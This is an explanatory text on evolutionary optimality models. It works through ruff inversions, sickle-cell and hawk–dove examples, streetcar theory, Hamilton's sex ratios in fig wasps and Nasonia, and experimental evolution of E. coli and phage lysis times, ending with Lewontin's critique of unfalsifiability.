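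In one respect the ruff is surprisingly close to Grafen's imaginary organism. Mating rarely reshuffles the genes inside an inversion, so the many genes that affect a male's size, plumage and behaviour pass to his offspring almost as if they were a single allele. But ruffs are diploid, and this changes how successful each type must be. In a haploid model, two strategies can coexist at equilibrium only if they are equally successful. Let *q* be the frequency of inverted copies, *p* = 1 − *q* that of ordinary ones, and *w* the fitness of birds with one of each, compared with 1 for birds with two ordinary copies. Treating the two inverted forms as one, the frequencies are steady when

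pw = p + qw, or w = p / (p − q)

If 8% of copies are inverted, *w* is 0.92/0.84, or about 1.10. Birds with the inversion must leave about 10% more offspring than the others to make up for the embryos that die. A biologist who relied on the gambit and measured this difference would wrongly conclude that independents were dying out.

### Tests of correlations in blue tits and guppies

Other studies test whether observed correlations match genetic ones. In 2007, Jarrod Hadfield and colleagues compared the two for plumage colour in blue tits. In *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies*, Herdegen-Radwan and Raubic (2026) cite this among the studies showing that observed correlations do not always reliably estimate genetic ones.

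Brommer and Kluen studied the behaviour of wild blue tit nestlings in Finland. Over three years they swapped two-day-old chicks between nests, so that siblings grew up in different nests and unrelated chicks grew up together. They used these swaps and family records to separate the effects of genes from those of the nest. When the chicks were about 16 days old, they held each one and recorded how much it struggled, how fast it breathed and how aggressively it reacted to being measured. They tested 2,896 nestlings from 271 families and found heritabilities of 16% to 29%.

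| Pair of traits | Observed correlation | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression and breathing rate | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Aggression and docility | −0.46 | −0.75 |
| Breathing rate and docility | 0.37 | 0.43 |

All three observed correlations had the same sign as the genetic ones but were weaker. For aggression and docility the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.043), but this was one of three tests, and the three correlations together did not differ significantly from their genetic counterparts (P = 0.16). The study is therefore better evidence that the signs agree than that the sizes differ. Brommer and Kluen cite an earlier review of 13 species that reached a similar conclusion, although most of its studies used domestic or laboratory animals.

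Much of the agreement is due to the environment. With heritabilities of 29% and 16%, the formula for the observed correlation implies that genes contributed only about −0.16 of the −0.46 correlation between aggression and docility. The rest came from non-genetic influences that happened to act in the same direction. If they had acted in the opposite direction, as food does in the example of egg-laying and survival, the observed correlation would have been positive.

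Herdegen-Radwan and Raubic studied captive guppies descended from wild fish caught in Trinidad. They placed each of 399 young fish in a dark chamber, opened the door and timed how long it took to swim out. They then recorded whether it was still alive at 15 to 16 months. Fish that took longer to emerge, and so were less bold, survived better. The observed correlation between emergence time and survival was 0.19 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.38), and the genetic correlation was 0.40 (0.05 to 0.69).

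Again the observed correlation had the right sign but was weaker. Herdegen-Radwan and Raubic consider the match close, but the intervals are so wide that the genetic correlation could be several times the observed one or slightly smaller. They also warn that such a match may be easier to find in a laboratory, where the animals' surroundings vary less. Wild guppies differ in how much they eat and how often they meet predators, so environmental effects are more likely to hide a genetic trade-off.

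None of these correlations shows whether selection has brought a trait to its optimum, as Grafen's gambit assumes. Springer and colleagues propose testing this assumption on traits with a simple molecular basis, such as the proteins that sperm and eggs use to recognize each other. New versions of these traits arise through single mutations whose effects researchers can measure, so they may be able to find out which versions were available to selection and whether it reached the best of them.

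## Whether long-term evolution justifies ignoring genetics

Selection can act only on the genetic variants that a population already has. In the sickle-cell example, most people lack the best phenotype because no allele breeds true for it. A new mutation could produce such an allele. Several theorists argue that mutation eventually removes most obstacles of this kind, and that a model without genes can therefore predict the phenotype that evolution eventually produces, even if it gets the intermediate steps wrong.

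### Two timescales

In the short term, evolution changes the frequencies of existing alleles. In the long term, mutations add new alleles, and each successful one starts another round of short-term change. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman (1997) used this distinction to reconcile two groups of theorists. They argued that most population genetics is about short-term evolution, while models that ignore genes are better suited to the long term.

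The dispute went back to the 1960s. *Population Genetics and Sociobiology* (2002) traces optimality modelling to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Many biologists mistakenly took the theorem as proof that selection always raises a population's average fitness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *Fitness maximization* that it covers only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if each allele's average effect on fitness stayed the same. That part can never be negative, but selection also changes these effects, because it changes which other alleles each allele is combined with. Average fitness could therefore fall in the earlier two-gene example without contradicting Fisher.

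Samuel Karlin later showed that the falls Moran had discovered were not just oddities. In a 1994 seminar reproduced on the Nobel Prize website (Nobel Prize, 2017), Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein described these results as a crisis for the theory of adaptation. They added that the crisis disturbed very few field biologists, who saw overwhelming evidence of adaptation and thought the problem lay in the mathematics.

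Moran and Karlin had studied internal stability in these models, which means that gene frequencies return to their old values after a small disturbance. In 1984 Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman asked when an internally stable state also has external stability, meaning that new mutations cannot invade it.

### Resisting every mutation

A simplified argument shows why external stability brings back the optimum. Let *w̄* be the average fitness in a population whose gene frequencies have settled, and suppose that some phenotype *i* would have a higher fitness, *w*ᵢ. Now let a mutation arise that gives its carriers phenotype *i* whatever other genes they have. While the mutation is rare, its share of the population grows each generation by a factor of

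wᵢ / w̄ > 1

so it spreads. A population that resists every mutation of this kind must therefore satisfy *w*ᵢ ≤ *w̄* for every possible phenotype. Since no phenotype in the population can then be above the average, none can be below it either, and all those present must be equally fit.

If fitness does not depend on what others do, this means that every individual has the best available phenotype. If fitness does depend on others, it means that the population is at a Nash equilibrium, where no individual could do better by switching strategy while the rest of the population stayed the same. The argument works for any number of genes, but only because it assumes that mutation can produce every phenotype in a form that other genes don't disrupt.

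An evolutionarily stable strategy must also resist mutants that do equally well while rare. In the earlier hawk–dove game, the stable strategy is to play hawk half the time. A rare mutant that plays hawk 60% of the time earns 0.5 per contest, the same as everyone else, so it could become more common by chance. But it earns 0.28 against other mutants like itself, while ordinary animals earn 0.30 against it. Selection therefore works against the mutant as it spreads.

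Eshel and Feldman proved a narrower result than the simplified argument suggests. They studied traits that depend on two genes, in populations that had settled close to an evolutionarily stable strategy. They found that a mutation able to upset such a population tends at first to move it towards that strategy. In the hawk–dove game, for example, if genetic constraints hold the population at 40% hawks, a hawk earns 0.8 per contest and a dove 0.6, so a mutation that makes its carriers more aggressive will spread and bring the population closer to the stable frequency of 50%.

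Uri Liberman continued this work in *External stability and ESS* (1988), which gives criteria for when a new mutant allele will increase. Bergman and his colleagues then used the idea of long-term evolution to discuss how traits that depend on many genes might converge on a stable strategy. Selten and Hammerstein regarded the 1984 result as an ingenious but limited first step, because it covered only the start of an invasion near the stable strategy.

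### The streetcar

Hammerstein gave the theory its best-known form in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution* (1996). He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the end of the line. At a temporary stop, gene frequencies have settled at values that depend on the details of inheritance. When a mutation arises that can invade, the population moves on to another stop. At the final stop, no further mutation can change how common each behaviour is.

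The sickle-cell example can be extended to three stages of evolution. In the first, no one carries the sickle allele and everyone is vulnerable to malaria. In the second, the sickle mutation has spread and the population has reached the mixture described in the last section. For the third stage, suppose that a copying error puts a normal and a sickle copy of the gene side by side on one chromosome. A person who inherits this chromosome from both parents has both versions of the gene and passes both to every child. If everyone with at least one such chromosome has the protected phenotype, the duplication spreads.

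| Stop | People with the protected phenotype | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal allele only | 0% | 0.85 |
| Normal and sickle alleles | 24% | 0.87 |
| Duplicated chromosome | almost 100% | 1.00 |

At the second stop, carriers of the duplication would have a fitness of 1, compared with an average of 0.87. If one chromosome in a thousand carried the duplication at first, a tenth would carry it after about 35 generations, and nine-tenths after roughly another hundred. By then 99% of people would have at least one copy. The duplication could invade even if it harmed people whose other chromosome carried a sickle allele, because few people at the second stop have a sickle allele to pass on.

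*Allelic Divergence Precedes and Promotes Gene Duplication* proposes that two alleles generally become different first, and that the difference then favours a duplication. The mosquito *Culex pipiens* seems to be an example. Common insecticides attack one of its enzymes, and one version of the gene for that enzyme makes the mosquito resistant but harms it where there is no insecticide. Mosquitoes with one resistant and one ordinary copy can do best where people spray moderately, and some mosquitoes carry both copies on one chromosome and pass them on together. Some of these chromosomes also carry mutations that do harm when a mosquito inherits two copies of the chromosome, so the duplication may only take the population to another temporary stop.

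Selten and Hammerstein proved two theorems about final stops in a standard two-gene model. The first is that only a Nash equilibrium can be a final stop. The second is that a population in which every individual has the same phenotype is at a final stop if and only if that phenotype is an evolutionarily stable strategy. The second theorem supports the usual method in behavioural ecology more strongly, but it does not cover populations whose members differ in phenotype, which are common in nature.

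A final stop also need not be good for the population. At the stable mixture of hawks and doves, animals earn an average of 0.5 per contest, but they would earn 1 if all were doves. A population of doves is not a final stop, because a hawk mutation would invade it.

### Getting there

The theorems describe the endpoint of long-term evolution but do not show that a population will reach it. In the Nobel Prize seminar, Selten and Hammerstein said that long-term evolution must lead to a Nash equilibrium "if it converges at all". Convergence requires the right mutations, enough time and a path to the equilibrium along which each mutation can spread.

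#### Mutations

Some useful mutations are rare. Suppose that one arises once in every 100 million gene copies per generation and gives its carriers a 2% advantage. Most new mutations disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them, and this one would have about a 4% chance of avoiding that loss. A successful copy would take about 125,000 generations on average to arise in a population of 10,000 diploid animals, but only about 125 in a population of 10 million.

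Other obstacles can be overcome only by several mutations at once. In the two-gene example, the population ended up entirely *ab*, although *AB* was 10% fitter, because mating kept separating *A* from *B*. An inversion like the ruff's could hold *A* and *B* together and let *AB* spread, but selection has already removed both, so they would first have to reappear in the same animal.

A mutation can also create a new obstacle to reaching the optimum. Suppose the best bill depth is 10 mm, every bird's bill is 6 mm deep, and a mutation adds 4 mm per copy. Birds with one copy have ideal bills, while birds with two have 14 mm bills, which are as bad as the original ones. Selection therefore keeps both alleles, and at most half the birds have the best bill. A later mutation that adds 2 mm per copy can replace both alleles, since two copies produce a 10 mm bill. Such heterozygote advantage may be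 common while a population is adapting, even if long-standing cases are rare.

#### Time

The argument from long-term evolution requires the best phenotype to stay the same while the mutations arrive. Eshel and Feldman (2001), in *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection*, made this an explicit condition of their theory. In new circumstances, such as when a species has just colonized a habitat, they expect a population to be near a short-term equilibrium rather than a long-term one. For such a population, the details of inheritance may matter more than the optimum.

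#### A route

A population may be unable to evolve to a strategy even if no mutant could invade that strategy once it was established. Geritz (1998) explains that resistance to invasion and attraction through small evolutionary steps are independent properties of a strategy.

For example, let *x* be the value of some trait in the population and *y* its value in a rare mutant, and suppose that the mutant's advantage is

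(y − x)(2x − y)

If the population is at *x* = 0, the advantage is −*y*², so every mutant fails and the population is at a final stop. But if it starts at *x* = 0.1, the advantage is positive for any *y* between 0.1 and 0.2 and negative for any *y* below 0.1. Only mutants farther from zero can invade, so the population moves away from the stable value. A modeller who looked only for a strategy that resists invasion would predict an outcome that this population will never reach by small steps.

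Birch also describes models in which selection draws a population to a point where its average fitness is at a minimum. The population may then split into groups that evolve in different directions, so it would be wrong to predict a single best phenotype.

### Four claims about maximization

Birch argues that biologists often combine several claims when they say that selection maximizes fitness. He separates claims about where evolution stops from claims about which way it moves, and claims about a population's average fitness from claims about the phenotypes of its members.

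| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | At a maximum of average fitness | Towards higher average fitness |
| Individual phenotypes | Where every individual has its best available phenotype | Towards that point |

None of these claims implies any of the others. In the sickle-cell example, the mixture of alleles gives the highest average fitness possible with those alleles, but three-quarters of people do not have the best phenotype. If more than a quarter of people were protected at the start, selection would reduce that proportion while raising average fitness.

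Moran's models contradict both claims about average fitness, as does the hawk–dove game. Behavioural ecologists mostly need the claims about individuals. Birch accepts that, if only final stops count, the streetcar theory supports one of these claims, namely that evolution stops where every individual has its best available phenotype. But he points out that the theory gives no reason to expect populations to move reliably towards such a stop. In the theory, the outcome depends on mutation as well as selection, so the theory cannot show that selection alone tends to maximize fitness.

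This distinction matters when testing a model on living animals. A field biologist does not know whether the study population is at its final stop, and the theorems do not predict how long a temporary stop should last.

Rubin objects that models with and without genes may not match even in the long term. She argues that the match depends on particular assumptions about genetics, and that other assumptions are also plausible. In her hawk–dove models, for example, a few doves persist because two heterozygous "geese" can produce a dove. A defender of the streetcar theory can reply that this is only a temporary stop, since a mutation that made all its carriers geese would remove the problem.

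How quickly that would happen depends on what geese do when they meet. If they share the resource, the payoffs from the last section give a goose about 0.12 units more per contest than the average animal, so the mutation would have a substantial advantage. If they fight mildly, a goose earns only about 0.008 units more, so the mutation could take a very long time to become established, and small changes in the environment might matter more. The reply also assumes that such a mutation is possible, and Rubin questions this kind of assumption. Neither side can settle the matter without knowing how the genes affect the behaviour.

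### Grafen's links

In 1999 Grafen instead called for a general proof that changes in gene frequencies justify treating animals as if they were maximizing some quantity.

Variable environments had seemed to rule out such a proof. As the earlier clutch example showed, when years vary between good and bad, selection favours the strategy with the highest geometric mean, which is a property of a family line rather than of any one parent's decision. Grafen pointed out that recent models could be interpreted in terms of individuals. Under this interpretation, an animal should maximize its expected number of offspring relative to the rest of the population, because one extra offspring is a larger share of the next generation when others leave few.

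In the clutch example, a parent with a large clutch in a population of birds with small ones leaves 1.6/1.2, or 1.33, times as many young as its neighbours in good years and 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, times as many in bad years. The average is 1, so it gains nothing. A parent with a small clutch in a population of birds with large ones leaves 0.75 times as many in good years and 1.5 times as many in bad years, an average of 1.125. The small clutch is therefore better for an individual too, although it produces fewer young on average.

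This result requires its own assumption that if mutations can produce two phenotypes, other mutations can produce every random mixture of the two. Grafen describes this assumption as untrue but often reasonable.

From 2002 Grafen developed the idea into a project called Formal Darwinism, using models without mutation. Birch summarizes the main result, which concerns a set of possible phenotypes. All individuals have the best phenotype in the set if and only if no gene frequency is expected to change and selection does not favour any phenotype in the set, including those absent from the population.

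The result seems to conflict with the sickle-cell example, where a population without new mutations would stay at a mixture of phenotypes forever. Birch attributes this apparent conflict to what counts as an equilibrium. In that mixture, gene frequencies are constant, but protected people are fitter than average, so selection favours their phenotype and Grafen's second condition fails. A population made up entirely of heterozygotes meets both conditions, because everyone has the best phenotype and nobody has an advantage. But half of their children would lack the protected phenotype, and average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.74 in one generation. Grafen conceded that the way his result covers such cases seems to contain "an element of evasion".

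The links are mathematically valid, but they do not show that a population will settle into a state in which every individual has the best phenotype. Birch thinks some behavioural ecologists were too quick to cite them as a solid foundation for the field.

Grafen later defended maximization on more practical grounds. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, discuss social behaviour, where an animal can spread its genes by helping relatives. Inclusive fitness counts the offspring an animal would have without any social effects, plus its own effects on everyone's offspring, weighted by how closely related they are. Levin and Grafen accept that nobody has shown in a fully general model that animals maximize this quantity. The argument works best when the effects of different actions add up, and has problems when they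 don't, as when two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one. They still recommend the approach because it produces predictions that researchers can test without knowing the genes involved.

Birch likewise considers the phenotypic gambit a good way to generate hypotheses, but would not call a hypothesis knowledge until biologists have checked that it is compatible with the trait's actual genetics. This standard may be too strict. If a model predicts a precise value in advance and many populations match it, the match is itself evidence that their genetics have not kept them far from the optimum.

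## Tests that come closest to measuring fitness: sex ratios and evolving microbes

A correct prediction is better evidence for a model when the modeller has little room to adjust the model afterwards. Models of the sex ratio, the proportion of sons among an animal's offspring, leave unusually little room for adjustment. Their currency is the mother's genetic contribution to her grandchildren, which is very close to fitness. The simplest model needs only one measurement, the number of mothers laying eggs in the same place.

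Because microbes evolve quickly, a researcher can calculate the best value of a trait, then let a population evolve for hundreds of generations and see whether it reaches that value. This tests the phenotypic gambit, which is the assumption that inheritance will not keep a population from the best phenotype. Biologists also know the genes of these organisms well.

### Hamilton's sex ratio

When animals mate at random across a large population, selection favours equal numbers of sons and daughters if they take equal resources to produce. If males are scarce, each son finds more mates, so mothers of sons do better until the shortage ends. In 1967 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out which sex ratio selection favours when brothers compete with each other for mates, a situation biologists call local mate competition. In many small wasps, the young mate where they hatch and only the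 females fly away. If only one mother lays eggs at a site, she gains nothing from a second son if the first can fertilize all his sisters.

Suppose that *n* mothers lay equal clutches in a patch and their young mate there at random. One mother makes a fraction *x* of her offspring sons, and the others make a fraction *r* of theirs sons. Counting in clutches, the patch contains *S* = *x* + (*n* − 1)*r* sons and *n* − *S* daughters. The mother passes on her genes through her own daughters and through the daughters that her sons fertilize, so her fitness is

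W = (1 − x) + (x/S)(n − S) = 1 − 2x + nx/S

Its derivative is

dW/dx = −2 + n(n − 1)r/S²

At the evolutionarily stable ratio, a mother who does the same as everyone else cannot gain by changing. Setting *x* = *r* makes *S* equal to *nr*, and the derivative is then zero when

r = (n − 1)/2n

The ratio above needs a correction for wasps because their daughters develop from fertilized eggs and their sons from unfertilized ones. If a mother has mated with her brother, her daughters inherit genes from him that she also carries, which makes them more closely related to her. Her sons have no father, so inbreeding doesn't change their relatedness to her. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) gives Hamilton's corrected formula, which multiplies the ratio by (4*n* − 2)/(4*n* − 1).

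| Mothers sharing the patch | Sons, simple formula | Sons, corrected for wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

The zero in the top row means that a lone mother should lay just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

A sex ratio far from the optimum greatly reduces a mother's fitness. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that if all other mothers produced equal numbers of sons and daughters, one mother who produced only 10% sons would raise her fitness by 80%. Small errors matter much less. In their example of two mothers who each lay 210 eggs, the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. Selection should therefore produce a strong bias towards daughters more readily than an exact ratio.

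### The second wasp on a fly pupa

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* describes how its flightless males stay near the pupa and compete to mate with the females as they emerge. In 1980 John Werren used this species to test a more demanding prediction, about a female that lays on a pupa where another female has already laid eggs.

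Suppose the first female laid 10% sons, and the second lays *B* eggs for every egg of the first. Let *m* be the second female's sons, counted in the same units. By the same reasoning as before, and leaving out the correction for inbreeding, her fitness is highest when

m = √(0.1(1 + B)/2) − 0.1

If the second female lays as many eggs as the first, 22% of them should be sons. The share should rise to 35% if she lays half as many and to 60% if she lays a quarter as many. If she lays only a tenth as many, all of them should be sons, because a few sons can compete to mate with the first female's many daughters.

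Werren found, as predicted, that second females produced mostly sons when they laid few eggs relative to the first, and a larger share of daughters when they laid more. This is stronger evidence than a general excess of daughters, because the predicted proportion of sons ranges from about a fifth to 100% within one species.

The wasps' ability to adjust still has limits. West and colleagues report that *Nasonia* females detect other mothers by the eggs they have laid, not by meeting them, so a female who arrives before the others have laid can misjudge how many will share the patch. The simple model also leaves out sperm supply. A female who has run out of sperm can lay only sons, whatever ratio would be best, and *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022) links male-biased broods to a shortage of sperm.

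### Counting mothers in figs

Fig wasps seem well suited to testing Hamilton's formula. A female carrying pollen enters a fig and lays her eggs in its flowers. Her offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. In many species the mothers die inside, so a researcher can open the fig and count them.

In 1985 Allen Herre used fig wasps to test how inbreeding and the number of mothers in a fig affect the sex ratio. Species whose females usually lay alone are more inbred, so they should produce a smaller proportion of sons than other species, even in figs with the same number of mothers. Suppose half of a species' figs have one mother, half have three, and all yield equal numbers of daughters. Two-thirds of matings are then between siblings, and under Herre's version of the formula, two mothers sharing a fig should produce 20% sons. In a species whose figs normally have three mothers,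 a third of matings are between siblings, and two mothers sharing a fig should produce 23% sons. Herre's data supported both predicted effects, though the expected effect of inbreeding is small.

Later studies confirm the general pattern. Greeff and Kjellberg assembled 36 data sets on 25 species and found that the proportion of sons almost always rose with the number of mothers. It fell in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers, and in one of the 25 that included figs with three. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical values of about 10% sons with one mother, 25% with two and 40% with four, which look close to the values from Hamilton's formula.

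The fit is poorer when researchers compare each species with its own prediction. On average, broods from two mothers had 1.5 percentage points too few sons, and broods from three mothers had 4.3 points too few. The proportion of sons was below the prediction in 16 of 24 species with two mothers and in 17 of 20 with three. Lone mothers are harder to judge because the model gives no exact figure for them. Their broods average about 12% sons, but some apparently surplus sons are useful because males must also chew an exit through the wall of the fig. In one species, a single male succeeds 63% of the time and four males succeed 89% of the time.

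#### Why the fit gets worse

West and colleagues say that females produce the best sex ratio less accurately in situations their species rarely meets. Suppose the wrong ratio in a three-mother fig reduces fitness by 2%. If a third of females lay in such figs, the average loss is about 0.7%. If only one in a thousand does, the loss is 0.002%, and selection has almost no effect. In a species whose females usually lay alone, they may treat a shared fig much like an unshared one, which would also explain why the error is usually too few sons.

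Other explanations are possible, and some would mean that the wasps do better than they appear to. The theory predicts the sex ratio among eggs, but researchers usually count adults. In one species, 23% of male larvae died, compared with 4% of females. At those rates, a brood with 30% sons at laying would have 26% when the adults emerged. That difference is about the average gap for three mothers. In another species, however, more females than males died during development, so we cannot assume that male deaths explain the gap in every species.

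The count of mothers can also be wrong. Herre and his co-workers remarked in a review that Hamilton's own data seemed to fit his predictions least well. In the species he studied, females sometimes fight to the death inside the fig, so some of the dead females he counted may have laid few or no eggs. If only two of three dead females had laid eggs, the expected ratio would be nearer 21% than 30%.

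#### Do the wasps count?

A fig wasp can produce roughly the predicted sex ratio without responding to the number of other mothers. Females of several species lay most of their sons first. If a female lays 12 sons and then only daughters, 12% of her offspring are sons when she is alone and lays 100 eggs. If another mother leaves her room for only 50 eggs, 24% are sons, which is close to the prediction for two mothers. In seven species, mothers sharing a fig with one other female laid about as many sons as lone mothers but fewer daughters, as this rule predicts.

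This rule can't be the whole explanation. In five species, each mother lays more sons when she shares a fig. Experimenters also put females together but let only one produce offspring, either by cutting off the others' egg-laying organs or by irradiating those females so that their eggs did not develop. In both species tested, the remaining female produced more sons than she would have alone.

Most fig wasp studies report the average ratio for a whole brood, which is another weakness. If two mothers should each lay 25% sons but one lays none and the other 50%, the average is still correct though neither mother behaves as predicted. Steven Orzack has criticized the fig wasp work for this, because the model predicts what each mother should do. Broods also vary more than they would by chance alone. Greeff and Kjellberg note that nobody has tested whether the variation in fig wasps is heritable.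 If it is, selection has not established one best strategy throughout the population.

Some larger discrepancies occur in other kinds of wasp. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* discusses groups that produce very few sons even when many mothers share a patch, and considers the effects of infanticide and of some females dominating reproduction. The mothers' kinship may also matter, and Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship*, extended the theory to females that share a patch with their sisters. Such extensions may be correct, but each adds a quantity that researchers must measure, and the original model allowed a strong test because it needed so few.

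### Bacteria evolving towards a calculated optimum

In 2002 Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson tested an optimality model of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* by letting the bacteria evolve. The model represented the cell's metabolism as a network of chemical reactions. In the model, the cell had to make each intermediate chemical as fast as it used it, and nutrients could enter only at a limited rate. Within these limits, the model calculated the reaction rates that would give the fastest growth.

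As an example of a much smaller network, suppose a cell takes in 10 units of food per hour. To make one unit of new cell material, it uses 1 unit of food as raw material and burns another 0.5 units for energy. The cell can then make at most 10/1.5, or about 6.7, units per hour. If it makes only 5, it is wasting food or using an inefficient set of reactions.

*E. coli* initially grew more slowly on glycerol than the model predicted. The researchers kept the bacteria growing on glycerol for 40 days, about 700 generations, so that faster-growing mutants could take over. In repeated experiments, the growth rate rose to the calculated optimum. The initial mismatch therefore arose because the bacteria were not yet adapted to glycerol, not because the model was wrong. But a model of this kind needs the rate of food intake as an input, so it tests how efficiently cells convert food into growth, not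 what rate of intake they could evolve.

In a 2005 experiment, Dekel and Alon studied the Lac proteins, which *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. Making these proteins helps the cell when lactose is present but uses resources that could go to growth. They measured both effects and calculated the amount of protein that would give the fastest growth at each lactose concentration.

In a simplified version, let *Z* be the amount of protein, let the benefit to growth be *bZ*, and let the loss be *cZ*². The net effect, *bZ* − *cZ*², is greatest at *Z* = *b*/(2*c*). More lactose makes each unit of protein more useful, which raises *b* and therefore the best amount of protein. With no lactose, *b* is zero and the cell should make none.

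Bacteria kept at different lactose concentrations evolved to the predicted protein levels within a few hundred generations, again with no clear shortfall. This is good evidence that selection can precisely adjust a trait if suitable mutations are available. It is a weaker test of a modeller's ability to guess how a trait helps and harms fitness, because Dekel and Alon had already measured these effects in the same organism.

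### When a virus should burst its host

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. After a phage enters a cell, it takes *E* minutes to complete its first offspring. New phages then accumulate at a roughly constant rate until the cell bursts (lysis) at time *L*. Later lysis releases more offspring but delays the next generation.

Suppose that phages find new hosts almost at once and that the cell produces *b* successful offspring per minute after time *E*. If the phage population grows at rate *r*, it multiplies by exp(*rL*) in each generation, so

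exp(rL) = b(L − E), or r = ln[b(L − E)]/L

Setting the derivative of *r* with respect to *L* to zero gives

L − E = 1/r

The time between the first offspring and lysis, called the lysis interval, should therefore be shorter when the phage population is growing faster. This is a version of the marginal value theorem, with the infected cell as the patch. The phage population grows faster where bacteria are dense, because released phages soon find new hosts, so lysis should come earlier there than where bacteria are sparse.

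#### Phages that missed the optimum

Heineman and Bull (2007), in *Testing Optimality with Experimental Evolution*, let the phage T7 evolve at high and low host densities. It came close to the predicted lysis time when hosts were dense. When hosts were sparse and the model predicted later lysis, one population did not change detectably and the other moved only part of the way to the predicted time. Heineman and Bull attribute the failure to a faulty trade-off in the model, not to a lack of mutations. The model assumes that a phage keeps producing offspring at the same rate while it delays lysis, but T7 did not when its normal lysis mechanism was suppressed, so waiting brought less benefit than the model assumed.

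Chantranupong and Heineman (2012), in *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time*, tested two smaller phages, ΦX174 and ST-1, using a fuller model that allows lysis times to vary between cells. For ΦX174 on its normal host, the best lysis interval is about 3.7 minutes under the simple formula and 5.5 minutes under the fuller model.

| Phage and host | Hours of evolution | Interval at start (min) | Predicted (min) | Final (min) |
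|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΦX174, normal host | 34 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| ΦX174, host that blocks lysis | 35.5 | No lysis | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| ΦX174, same host but sparse | About 26 | No lysis | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| ST-1 | 68 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

Over about 120 generations on its normal host, ΦX174's growth rate rose from 20.8 to 23.4 doublings an hour, but its lysis interval did not change significantly and remained about 6 minutes too long. Chantranupong and Heineman estimated that reaching the optimum would have added another 4.3 doublings an hour, so the mismatch was large enough to matter. ST-1's lysis interval changed in the predicted direction, but by less than half the predicted amount.

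The second host lacked a protein that ΦX174 normally needs for lysis. Mutants soon overcame this problem, which shows that lysis can evolve, but their interval settled near its value on the normal host. The predicted interval was 3.2 minutes longer when hosts were sparse than when they were dense, but the final intervals did not differ significantly. Placing every optimum a few minutes too early would not explain this result, because the phages should still have lysed later when hosts were sparse.

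The likely explanation is a genetic constraint. ΦX174's only known lysis gene overlaps a gene for a protein needed to assemble the virus, so a mutation that improves the timing of lysis may damage that protein. Chantranupong and Heineman also suggest that the phage's simple method of bursting cells may be hard to adjust finely. More time might have brought further change, but lack of time is less likely to be the main problem, because ΦX174 repeatedly returned to a similar interval and quickly recovered lysis on the difficult host.

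ST-1 also departed from the model, which had treated the time to first offspring as fixed. By the end, the phage burst cells about 4 minutes earlier, but about half of this came from producing its first offspring sooner. None of its mutations was in the known lysis gene. Looking only at total lysis time would have overestimated how far the phage had moved towards the predicted interval.

A phage can reach the predicted phenotype through unexpected genes. Bull and Wang (2010), in *Optimality models in the age of experimental evolution and genomics*, concluded that wrong assumptions about genetics had caused some models to fail, but that populations had sometimes evolved as predicted through mutations that decades of genetic research gave no reason to expect. The gambit needs some genetic route to the optimum, whether or not biologists have identified it beforehand.

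#### Comparing existing viruses

*An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture* (Kannoly, Singh and Dennehy, 2022) compared strains of another phage, λ, instead of waiting for a better one to evolve. Mutations in one gene gave the strains lysis times from 30 to 140 minutes. The researchers grew each strain with fresh bacteria for three hours, then transferred a thousandth of the phages to a new culture. They completed five rounds, or about 15 generations.

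Strains with lysis times between 60 and 100 minutes produced the most phages. The ordinary λ strain, at 63 minutes, was within this range, and strains outside it produced up to a million times fewer. The experiment shows that an intermediate lysis time is best under these conditions, but Kannoly and colleagues had not calculated an optimum in advance, so the size of any shortfall from a predicted optimum cannot be given. The range is also wide, and the most productive strains may have begun to run out of bacteria, which would hide differences between them. The result also does not show that λ would evolve to the best lysis time if it started with a different one. An intermediate lysis time was also best in an earlier comparison of λ strains, but it was not the time the model had predicted.

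In *Evolutionarily Optimal Phage Life-History Traits*, Roughgarden (2026) treats the existence of an optimum as established and proposes a new model for calculating it. The model describes phages and bacteria while both populations are growing exponentially, and it assumes that phages that fail to infect a cell in one generation are lost. It predicts that phages will evolve to burst their hosts later where infection is harder and earlier where conditions favour virus production. Biologists have few data on how lysis times vary between natural habitats, so they cannot yet say whether wild phages follow this pattern.

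## Whether an optimality model can be shown wrong

When phage T7's lysis time differed from the prediction, Heineman and Bull had evidence that the model's trade-off was wrong. But a biologist can change the model after any failed prediction, even without such evidence. If every failure leads to a new model in which the behaviour is optimal, no observation can count against the view that selection optimizes behaviour.

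### Lewontin's charge

Richard Lewontin, an American geneticist, made this objection in the late 1970s. His example was a study by Gordon Orians and Nolan Pearson of birds that carry food to a nest. They had calculated what size of prey a bird should bring back to deliver energy as fast as possible. The birds chose larger prey than a random sample of what was available, but not as large as the model predicted. Orians and Pearson suggested that the birds were returning more often than feeding alone would require, because frequent visits discourage predators.

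Lewontin objected that this reasoning could not be shown wrong. Orians and Pearson counted the birds' preference for large prey as support for the model. When the preference was weaker than the model predicted, they proposed that the birds also had a second problem to solve. A theorist who can add problems can make any behaviour look like the best solution to some combination of them.

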